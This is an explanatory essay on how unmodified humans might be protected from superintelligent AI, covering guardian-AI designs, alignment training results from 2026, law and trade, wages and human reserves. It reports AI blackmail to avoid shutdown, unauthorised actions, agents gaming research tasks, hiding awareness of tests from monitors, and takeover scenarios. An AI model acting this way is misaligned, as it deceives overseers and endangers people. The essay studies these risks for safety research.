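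In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It could also check each action an AI agent planned to take by estimating the chance of serious harm, and a separate mechanism would block the action if that chance was too high. Without goals, the Scientist AI would have no motive to deceive anyone. But it could not pursue a rogue AI by itself, and people would have to stop others from turning it into an agent.

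| Design | The AI's task | If people object | How long the protection lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Act on wishes that people would share after reflection | Strong objections can outweigh weak support, but the AI predicts them and holds no vote | Until people's extrapolated wishes change |
| AI nanny | Prevent disaster while people decide | It avoids actions that a strong majority would oppose | At most 200 years, after which a more intelligent AI takes over |
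| Maternal AI | Care about people more than about itself | People can appeal to it but cannot dismiss it | As long as the instinct survives |
| Written constitution | Follow stated values under human oversight | Developers can retrain the model | Until the company changes the text or loses control |
| Scientist AI | Answer questions and estimate risks | People can ignore it or switch it off | As long as people act on its answers |

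The nanny AI's rule about majorities would do little to protect unmodified humans if they became a minority. Yudkowsky's scheme would protect them better, because it lets a few people who care intensely outweigh many who barely care.

### Why "keep humans as they are" is hard to specify

None of these designs includes an instruction to let people remain unmodified, which might be the one unmodified humans want most. Goertzel hoped that people who preferred to remain "legacy humans" could do so, but he did not put this among the nanny's goals. Such a goal is harder to write than it looks. Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An instruction to keep humans as they are could also go wrong if taken literally, though in less outlandish ways.

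The instruction is easiest to get wrong in medicine. A vaccine makes a lasting change to the immune system and a pacemaker puts a machine in the chest, so the instruction would forbid both. An exception for treatments that restore normal function would depend on how "normal" was defined. Ageing is normal, so an AI might withhold a drug that slowed it. Or it might take "as they are" to mean as they are today, and stop anyone from getting older.

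The AI would also have to refuse an adult who wanted a memory implant, which would protect that person's biology but reduce their say in how they live. If the instruction instead allows free choices, some people's choices put pressure on others. For example, once most surgeons have implants, a hospital may stop hiring those without them.

Children complicate any rule that depends on choice. An embryo cannot agree to genetic changes or to going without them. If some enhancements work only early in life, parents who refuse them make a decision their child can never reverse. The AI would have to decide whose wishes count and from what age, a question that families already take to court in ordinary medical care.

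An AI could follow the instruction exactly, without touching anybody, and still change everyone by talking to them. If it argued far better than any human, it might persuade nearly everyone to agree to nearly anything. It could not avoid influencing people altogether, because every conversation changes the listener a little. A reasonable test is whether people would still agree after learning exactly how the AI had persuaded them, but this test works only if the AI explains its methods honestly.

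An AI instructed to keep people unchanged could do so most reliably by controlling their surroundings. It might keep everyone healthy, well fed and entertained in a place with no dangerous tools and no important decisions to make. This would follow the instruction very well, but most people would call it captivity, even if it were comfortable.

One response is to specify what AI must not do to people, and leave open what people should be like. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed a version of this in his 2022 essay series *«Boundaries»*. He described a two-part boundary between a person's inside and the environment. The world affects the person through the passive part, such as the eyes and skin, and the person affects the world through the active part, such as the hands and voice.

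The boundary holds if everything from outside enters through its passive part. More exactly, an observer who knows the present state of the person and the boundary should not be able to predict the person's next inner state any better by also knowing the environment. Any improvement in the prediction is a leak, which researchers could in principle measure in bits as conditional mutual information.

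A guardian could then follow a rule of consent. It would cross someone's boundary only if that person understood what would happen, agreed without threats and could change their mind. The rule handles medicine and voluntary enhancement well, because it would allow a vaccine or an implant only with consent. It would also forbid captivity if it protected both people's bodies and their ability to affect the world.

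A rule against crossing a person's boundaries without consent is harder to apply to persuasion, because words come in through the eyes and ears, as influence normally does. Children would still need someone else to consent for them. A guardian AI could also respect every boundary while taking all the farmland, so the rule would have to cover the air, water and food that people depend on.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might enforce a rule of this kind. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as harm, and a verifier to check each of the AI's plans against both. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the model, and nobody has a model of human society that is nearly precise enough.

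### Passing the aims on

Even a guardian with the right aims would not be the most capable AI for long. Under recursive self-improvement, a successor might arrive every few months, and each generation would have to pass its aims to the next. If each handover succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, *n* handovers all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. For a hundred handovers, that probability is about 0.37 when *p* is 0.99 and about 0.90 when *p* is 0.999. With a new generation every month, a hundred handovers would take just over eight years.

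The answer changes a great deal if the failures are related, or if someone can catch them.

| How handovers fail | Chance that the aims survive 100 handovers |
|---|---|
| 1 percent risk each time, independently | 37 percent |
| 0.1 percent risk each time, independently | 90 percent |
| 1 percent risk that the method never works, otherwise no failures | 99 percent |
| 1 percent risk at first, halving each time | 98 percent |
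| 1 percent risk at first, growing by 5 percent each time | Zero (about 12 percent after 50 handovers) |
| 1 percent risk each time, with a check that catches nine failures in ten | 90 percent |
| The same, with two such checks that miss different failures | 99 percent |

The hopeful rows are plausible if a method that works once tends to keep working, or if each generation is better at alignment than the last. Anthropic says well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed, or stop development if they found none. It also describes the opposite case, in which rare faults in today's models compound as those models build their successors, and people understand the faults less and less. The risk could also rise because each new system is harder for its predecessor to examine.

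Small changes are a particular danger because they compound. Suppose each successor keeps 99 percent of its predecessor's concern for people. Anyone who compares each model only with the one before will see almost no difference, but after a hundred generations about 37 percent of the original concern remains.

Error correction could help with this. Developers could compare every new model with the original statement of its aims, keep older models running to inspect newer ones, and go back to the previous generation if a check fails. Systems built by different teams would be better for these inspections than copies of one model, because several checks that miss the same errors are little better than one.

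Holding every generation to the original also preserves the original's mistakes. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks give a superintelligence its aims and ask for glorious deaths in battle. A good lineage would have to resist accidental changes but let people make deliberate ones.

### What alignment training achieved in 2026

The best evidence that good conduct can carry over to new situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's models on fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI to do wrong. In one, the model has read emails about an affair and could use them to blackmail the man who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across three such tests.

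The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this training data, it fell to about 1 percent.

They got the same result from a set of conversations more than 28 times smaller, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These conversations were much less like the test, so the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and then revised it to fit the constitution. Without that revision, the rate was 19 percent.

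In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The same work found that models trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test did much better on the test but no better on separate audits, so the training mostly hid the problem. The researchers also found a gap between what a model said "Claude" believes and what it said it believes itself, which suggests that it had not fully taken on the character. They do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

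*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalize unusually well on the failures they measured, while Lindsey described what often happens across the company's training as a whole.

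Real incidents support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but a later model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills. The testers had deliberately removed its cybersecurity safeguards, which may make the case less typical. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this and several similar incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, either of which would make a guardian dangerous.

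Some researchers nevertheless think current models are in fairly good shape. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote that he would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human, though it would be close. He remained very worried about future models.

### Can a weaker system align a stronger one?

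People will have to align systems more capable than they are, and each guardian will have to align a more capable successor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. A model with half a billion weights taught one with four billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. In this experiment, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between teacher and student.

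The agents' methods carried over only in part. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had recovered 78 percent of the gap on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had not drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model, having tried only one simple way to do so.

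The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was meant to judge and read off the result. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they still understood what the agents had done.

In August, Anthropic described a test much closer to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix the faults of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score with just over 2,000 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. This is impressive for so little data, but the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training, and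 the score covers only faults for which someone had built a benchmark. The result therefore does not show whether the chance of a successful handover is 0.99, 0.999 or much lower.

In the wider study, another Claude model read about 1,600 records of the automated research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning. That tendency may not last. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

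Researchers may need to look inside the models instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool from two copies of a model. One copy describes the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Auditors still have to confirm the tool's descriptions by other means, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

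### What a guardian would need

The case for a guardian AI assumes first that developers can give an AI the right aims before it is too powerful to correct. In 2026, developers could reduce particular kinds of AI misconduct, sometimes to almost nothing, but could not yet rule out other kinds. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent systems "an unsolved problem".

The guardian must also be able to stop every dangerous rival. This is easiest if the guardian is built first, which gives its builders a reason to hurry and spend less time checking its aims. If attack is much easier than defence, the task becomes very hard, because the guardian has to protect eight billion people everywhere, while a rogue system might need only one engineered virus.

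Someone has to choose the aims of an AI that protects people. A company can write a constitution for its customers, but an AI that protects everyone would need aims that people with very different religions and politics could accept, including people who don't want such an AI. Goertzel acknowledged that his proposed "AI nanny" would require either unusually close cooperation between governments or one group installing it without asking the others.

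Finally, people must keep a way to correct the guardian after it has become more capable than they are. Whoever controls an override that works at any time can misuse it, but without one, people have to trust the guardian to listen. Goertzel proposed instructing his AI nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, and admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

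## The case for protecting people through law, property and trade

A working legal order can protect the weak even if the strong don't care about them, as long as the strong are better off dealing with the weak than robbing them. A guardian AI, by contrast, would have to care about people. Most people already live safely among others who are richer, cleverer or better armed. Supporters of this approach think unmodified humans could live similarly among AI systems, if they owned enough to live on and the systems also wanted the courts to keep working.

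### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people worry too much about whether AI will share their values and too little about whether it will share their laws. He compares this to choosing a country to live in. Most people would want a place where they could earn a good living, buy things cheaply and keep their belongings safe, and few would choose by the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. A retiree would care less about jobs but just as much about theft.

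Hanson thinks people should want AI systems to be productive and law-abiding while the systems are roughly as capable as humans. Once the systems are far more capable, people will be like retirees with little to sell, and will depend on AI to respect their property. People would be protected because the same rules apply to everyone. If AI systems settle their own disputes under the property law that protects humans, a system that seized someone's house would weaken its claim to its own data centre.

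In a follow-up post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots live mixed together and share institutions, so that many alliances include both. He adds that he isn't saying people have nothing to fear from robots.

His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies the idea to "ems", copies of human brains running on computers. Once ems can do the most valuable jobs cheaply, "they're cheap enough to do everything", he told The Jim Rutt Show. Ordinary humans cannot compete, so they retire and live on their investments. Humans own nearly everything at the start, and the em economy grows so fast that even a small investment could soon support its owner. But people who own nothing when wages collapse would gain nothing from this growth. Ems might feel some loyalty to the humans they were copied from, which is less likely for an AI trained from scratch.

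### Making peace pay

The law could also give AI systems a reason of their own to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that an AI system is its developer's property. The company may switch it off or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to do so if the system's aims differ from its own. A capable system that expects this has a reason to strike first. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe the situation with made-up payoffs:

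| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

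A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. AIs would also have little reason to trust humans to keep honouring a right not to be switched off, because humans would be giving something up and getting nothing in return.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

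That calculation assumes that both sides are perfectly patient. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but it can also make trade the worse choice no matter how many trades follow. If each side values the next trade at a fraction *d* of the present one, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, trade remains the better choice only if the two sides discount the future by at most about 20 percent a year.

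A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. In this model, a 0.1 percent chance each day is enough to make attacking more profitable. The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds don't predict anything, but the problem applies to any AI that expects to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no known end.

Even when both sides would do better by trading than by attacking, the model has two stable outcomes. Both sides trade if each expects the other to trade, and both attack if each expects the other to attack. Granting rights early might therefore help simply by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

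There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases were human and still had something to offer each other, and it is uncertain whether humans would still have something to offer AI.

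A peaceful settlement could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent by fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent. If AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent, they could expect about 98 percent by fighting, and humans would have to settle for 1 or 2 percent, though that might still be plenty in a much larger economy.

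Contract rights could make AIs rich, and rich AIs could buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and they would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying. They make no strong prediction about voting rights. They mean their proposal for AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but would still risk losing a war. They write that a system able to defeat humanity with almost no losses would kill us whether or not AIs had these rights.

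### A ceiling on wages

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell, but two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on them.

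Alice has only so many hours in a day, so she hires Betty. An AI can run another copy of itself, so it can do the tax return for the price of the computing time. Nobody would pay Betty more than that for the same work. If the computing time to replace an hour of her work costs $1, she can earn at most $8 in an eight-hour day. Trade would still benefit both sides, but $8 a day would not cover food and rent in most cities.

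Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs can copy themselves, and say that the outcome depends on what AIs are short of. If they are short of chips, they may pay people to maintain their servers, because people don't need chips to live. If they are short of energy, people compete with them for it simply by eating and keeping warm, and the AIs would gain more by taking the energy than by trading.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives the ceiling on wages more formally. When AI can do all kinds of work and computing power keeps growing, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute has other valuable uses, and Restrepo expects the average wage to be higher than before. But wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

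Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee humans important work of their own. If only humans did an essential task, it would hold back the whole economy as everything else expanded, so AI would do some of it too. Humans would be in a similar position to a small country trading with a vast one that makes both of the traded goods and sets their prices.

According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that some human work might never be automated because it isn't important enough to be worth the compute. His examples of work that growth may not require include crafts, hospitality and even academic economics. But in his model, people keep these jobs because there are already so many workers for them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

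The ceiling may fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that AI could do today for $600,000 a year would cost about $46,000 after one year, $3,600 after two and less than $300 after three. But Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the trend may not hold for work such as plumbing. Demand for chips could also keep the price up.

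The supply of AI agents is also still limited. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once, or billions of agents if they used efficient open models. That many advanced agents would put great pressure on office workers but would not replace the whole human workforce.

### Competing with computers for land

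Whether people can live on their wages also depends on the price of food. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Matthew Barnett, 2025) models output as depending on technology, labour, capital and land. Labour includes AI workers, and the supply of land is fixed. If labour and capital both double, wages change by a factor of 2^(−*c*), where *c* measures how much output depends on land. With *c* at 0.1, wages fall by about 7 percent with each doubling. A million-fold expansion of labour and capital would cut wages by 75 percent unless a fourfold increase in productivity from technology offset the fall.

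AI might well deliver a fourfold improvement, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land and energy pushes wages down.

In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below what people need to live, because workers die and the resulting shortage pushes wages back up. If AI can replace human workers, the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of the energy an AI worker uses, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

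Restrepo is more hopeful about average wages partly because he assumes computing power keeps growing without limit. Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether land and energy become scarce faster than technology improves how efficiently they are used.

Property rights might not survive such scarcity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that if AI replaces workers and multiplies rapidly, it could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend what they own. Wages might also not fall early enough to warn people. In a simplified scenario in the paper, they rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

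### What could replace wages

Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect that full automation will cause wages to collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it could still be right for people who have investments.

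The effects could be uneven well before full automation. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, national output is 32 percent higher by 2030, but wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have otherwise.

An example shows how unequal an economy without wages could become. Suppose the richest tenth of people own 80 percent of capital and earn 30 percent of wages, while the poorer half own 2 percent of capital and earn 20 percent of wages. If wages make up 60 percent of all income, the richest tenth receive half of the total and the poorer half about 13 percent. If wages disappear, those shares become 80 percent and 2 percent. If the economy also grew tenfold, the poorer half would be more than 50 percent richer on average, but anyone who owned nothing would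 have no income.

Several arrangements could take the place of wages:

| Source of support | How people would receive it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private investments | They live on shares, rent and interest | Many people own almost nothing, and others may lose what they have |
| A public fund | The state buys shares in AI companies and pays everyone an equal dividend | A government can spend the fund or cut the dividend |
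| Taxes on AI profits | The state pays everyone a basic income | Companies can lobby against the tax or move abroad |
| Guaranteed land and energy | Everyone has a right to enough for food and heat, which they cannot sell | AI companies have a growing incentive to take the land |

If the economy grew a hundredfold, a tax of only 1 percent would give each person as much as today's average income. But if land also became a hundred times more expensive, that income might not buy enough food. People could therefore need a physical guarantee, such as reserved land and sunlight, as well as money.

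Ownership might keep people comfortable without giving them much say. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. A public fund could give citizens votes as well as dividends, but those votes would matter only if managers had to follow them. The state would also do better to buy shares in AI companies before they become much more valuable, while voters still have the influence to insist on it.

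### Institutions that no longer need people

All these arrangements rely on institutions that have served people partly because they needed people. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence that may follow when economies, states and cultures no longer need human participation. People as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

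In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore make much of their money by hiring people and selling them what they want. If AI does the work and machines use most of what the economy produces, output could grow rapidly while factories supply data centres instead of households. A company that insisted on human oversight would probably be slower than its rivals and lose business to them.

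Culture has depended on people in a less obvious way, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, spread and respond to ideas, so a harmful belief might last without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' systems adopt the same character.

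Citizens have some power over their governments because governments depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't have to tax them. A government funded by AI profits might be able to do the same. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would obey an order to fire on a crowd unless someone had designed them to refuse.

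The economy, the state and culture could in theory keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one to repair another often just moves the problem. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, it gains power over people who can no longer support themselves. This is a serious objection to relying on a public fund or a tax, since either would make people's income depend on the institution they most need to be able to oppose.

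At first, people might be well off but gradually lose influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford food or land. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions and strengthening democracy, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

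### Resistance, representation and precedent

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. The expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.

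Jedlička is right that a long decline without serious conflict is implausible, but people's power to resist depends largely on what they can refuse to do. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because soldiers may side with the crowd. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while AI still depends on human labour. Later movements could be much weaker even if people were just as angry.

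Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could represent people's interests. Each person might have an AI that read new laws, negotiated for them and warned them when a decision affected them. It could, for example, read a thousand-page bill overnight and explain the two pages that mattered. Delegates could help people who might otherwise be too slow or too confused to take part in an economy run by machines.

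However, a delegate can use only the power its owner has. Even an excellent lawyer can do little for a client with no property, no vote and no legal claim. Richer people might also buy better delegates, and a delegate that was good at persuading others could be as good at persuading its owner. Delegates would be most useful for exercising rights that people already hold equally, such as votes, if everyone had a delegate of similar quality and its maker could not secretly change whose interests it served.

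Groups with little power have sometimes kept their rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote. Governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. But this reasoning would not protect people who had nothing left to trade.

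Pensioners are a closer comparison, because they keep their homes and savings after they stop working. But they are safe because they can vote, and because most younger people have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves. These reasons might not apply to a whole species living among machines, since an AI has no reason to expect to become human.

Salib and Goldstein describe a much less happy case, the Portuguese Inquisition. Inquisitors targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, seized all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, since they could not recover a loan from someone in an Inquisition prison. As expected from Hanson's argument, robbing one group damaged trade for everyone. The Inquisition continued anyway because those who gained from the seizures did not bear most of the losses.

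### Who would still need the law

Protection through law depends above all on AIs, or their owners, continuing to need the legal order that protects everyone else. The announcement for the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that they will. People govern themselves by rules partly because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. AI systems without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

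AI systems would probably still need some rules. Two systems with different aims could both want the same power station, and fighting over it might destroy it. But they could settle the dispute through a private system that worked in milliseconds and did not recognise human claims. An AI could then take a farmer's land without making its own property less secure. Hanson's argument therefore depends on his advice that humans and AI should share institutions, and lawmakers would have to prevent a separate system from developing alongside the courts.

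The owners of AI might be no more reliable. A few companies could need courts to settle disputes among themselves but have little reason to protect anyone else's rights. People would be safer if the same shares, land titles and contracts that made the owners rich also supported everyone else, because the owners could not easily cancel other people's claims without casting doubt on their own. The Portuguese case suggests that this protection might still fail if the law allowed officials to single out one group.

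People would also need to own enough property before their wages fell too low to live on, and AI would have to remain too weak to seize that property easily. They would need to understand the law or have honest help with it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws written and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for people to use. Someone might then still own a farm on paper but be unable to find out why its water had been cut off.

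## The case for setting aside territory and resources for humans

Legal title to land protects a farmer only while a court will enforce it. A reserve would protect people more directly by leaving them all or part of Earth, and enough sunlight to live on, while AI used everything else. Supporters think a superintelligent civilisation would give up little by doing this, because nearly all of the Solar System's energy and raw material lies beyond Earth. The result would resemble the outcome Chalmers calls isolation.

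### What Earth's sunlight would cost

The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d* = 1.496 × 10^11 metres, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's disc has an area of π*R*², where the radius *R* is 6.37 × 10^6 metres. Earth therefore intercepts this share of the Sun's output:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (2.13 × 10^-5)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

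Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, or about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which is more than 8,000 times as much power as the whole human economy uses. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 8 × 10^11 watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Crops turn very little sunlight into food, so people need far more land than they would if crops captured all of it, but they could manage with part of the planet.

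A civilisation that wanted all of the Sun's energy might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by less than a billionth. Delaying its expansion to keep Earth livable might be a greater loss. In a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that this would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI that wanted to settle other galaxies would lose a few by waiting, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually have.

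These figures compare Earth with everything an AI might one day own. When it first took power, an AI would have little beyond Earth, including every factory and power station there. Sparing people would therefore take up the largest share of its resources at the start, when it might also be in the greatest hurry.

### Whether an indifferent AI would pay

Yudkowsky objects that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away. The same tiny fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and nobody expects Arnault to send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He might send it if he wanted to, but his wealth would do little to explain the gift. Trade would probably not help, because, as with wages, a superintelligence could get what people offered elsewhere using fewer resources.

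Yudkowsky does not expect AI systems to settle for a modest amount of energy. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another. Developers also train their models to keep trying on hard problems, because persistent models are more useful.

Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans could take both the Sun's energy and Earth's, and that people would freeze even if it took only the Sun's. People who had just built one superintelligence might build a rival, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived and many of which are alive today because somebody likes having them around.

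Soares emphasises that this argument is conditional on an AI not caring about people at all, in which case it kills them. Christiano mainly disputes that an AI would care so little.

### How much caring would be enough

Christiano argues that if killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth or a trillionth more resources, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would determine whether it did so. He equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year. On that scale, Earth's share of the Sun's output would be worth about $45,000 a year in total, and people already spend far more than that to protect wildlife. An AI trained on human writing might pick up some of that concern.

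Soares accepts that an AI might care a little about something like humans, but expects it to produce an altered imitation of them. People who decided to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

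In a reply to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader finds a gap in this reasoning. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer an extra galaxy to either. A billionth of the reachable universe might well be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

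Greenblatt replies that some kinds of caring would lead an agent to set aside a small share of resources for others, whatever else it could do with them. Even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This seems right about people, but the reader doubts that it applies to systems trained by reward, and nobody has tested a system facing such a choice.

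How an AI spared people would matter too. Greenblatt expects preserving Earth to take more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans, and expects the shelter to take more than scanning their brains and running the copies on computers. Scanning might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared very little about people would have reason to choose the option that used the least. The shelter would keep unmodified humans alive with almost no say in how they lived, and no unmodified humans would remain after the scan.

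### Bargains and the chance of being watched

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them out of self-interest. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this case in an open letter to future AI systems, revised from a 2023 version by four other writers, in the hope that it will end up in their training data. An AI can destroy humanity later but might find it hard to bring humanity back, so waiting keeps its options open. Any aliens it meets might judge it by how it treated its makers. It may also build successors too far away for it to control, and would then benefit from a norm against killing one's creator.

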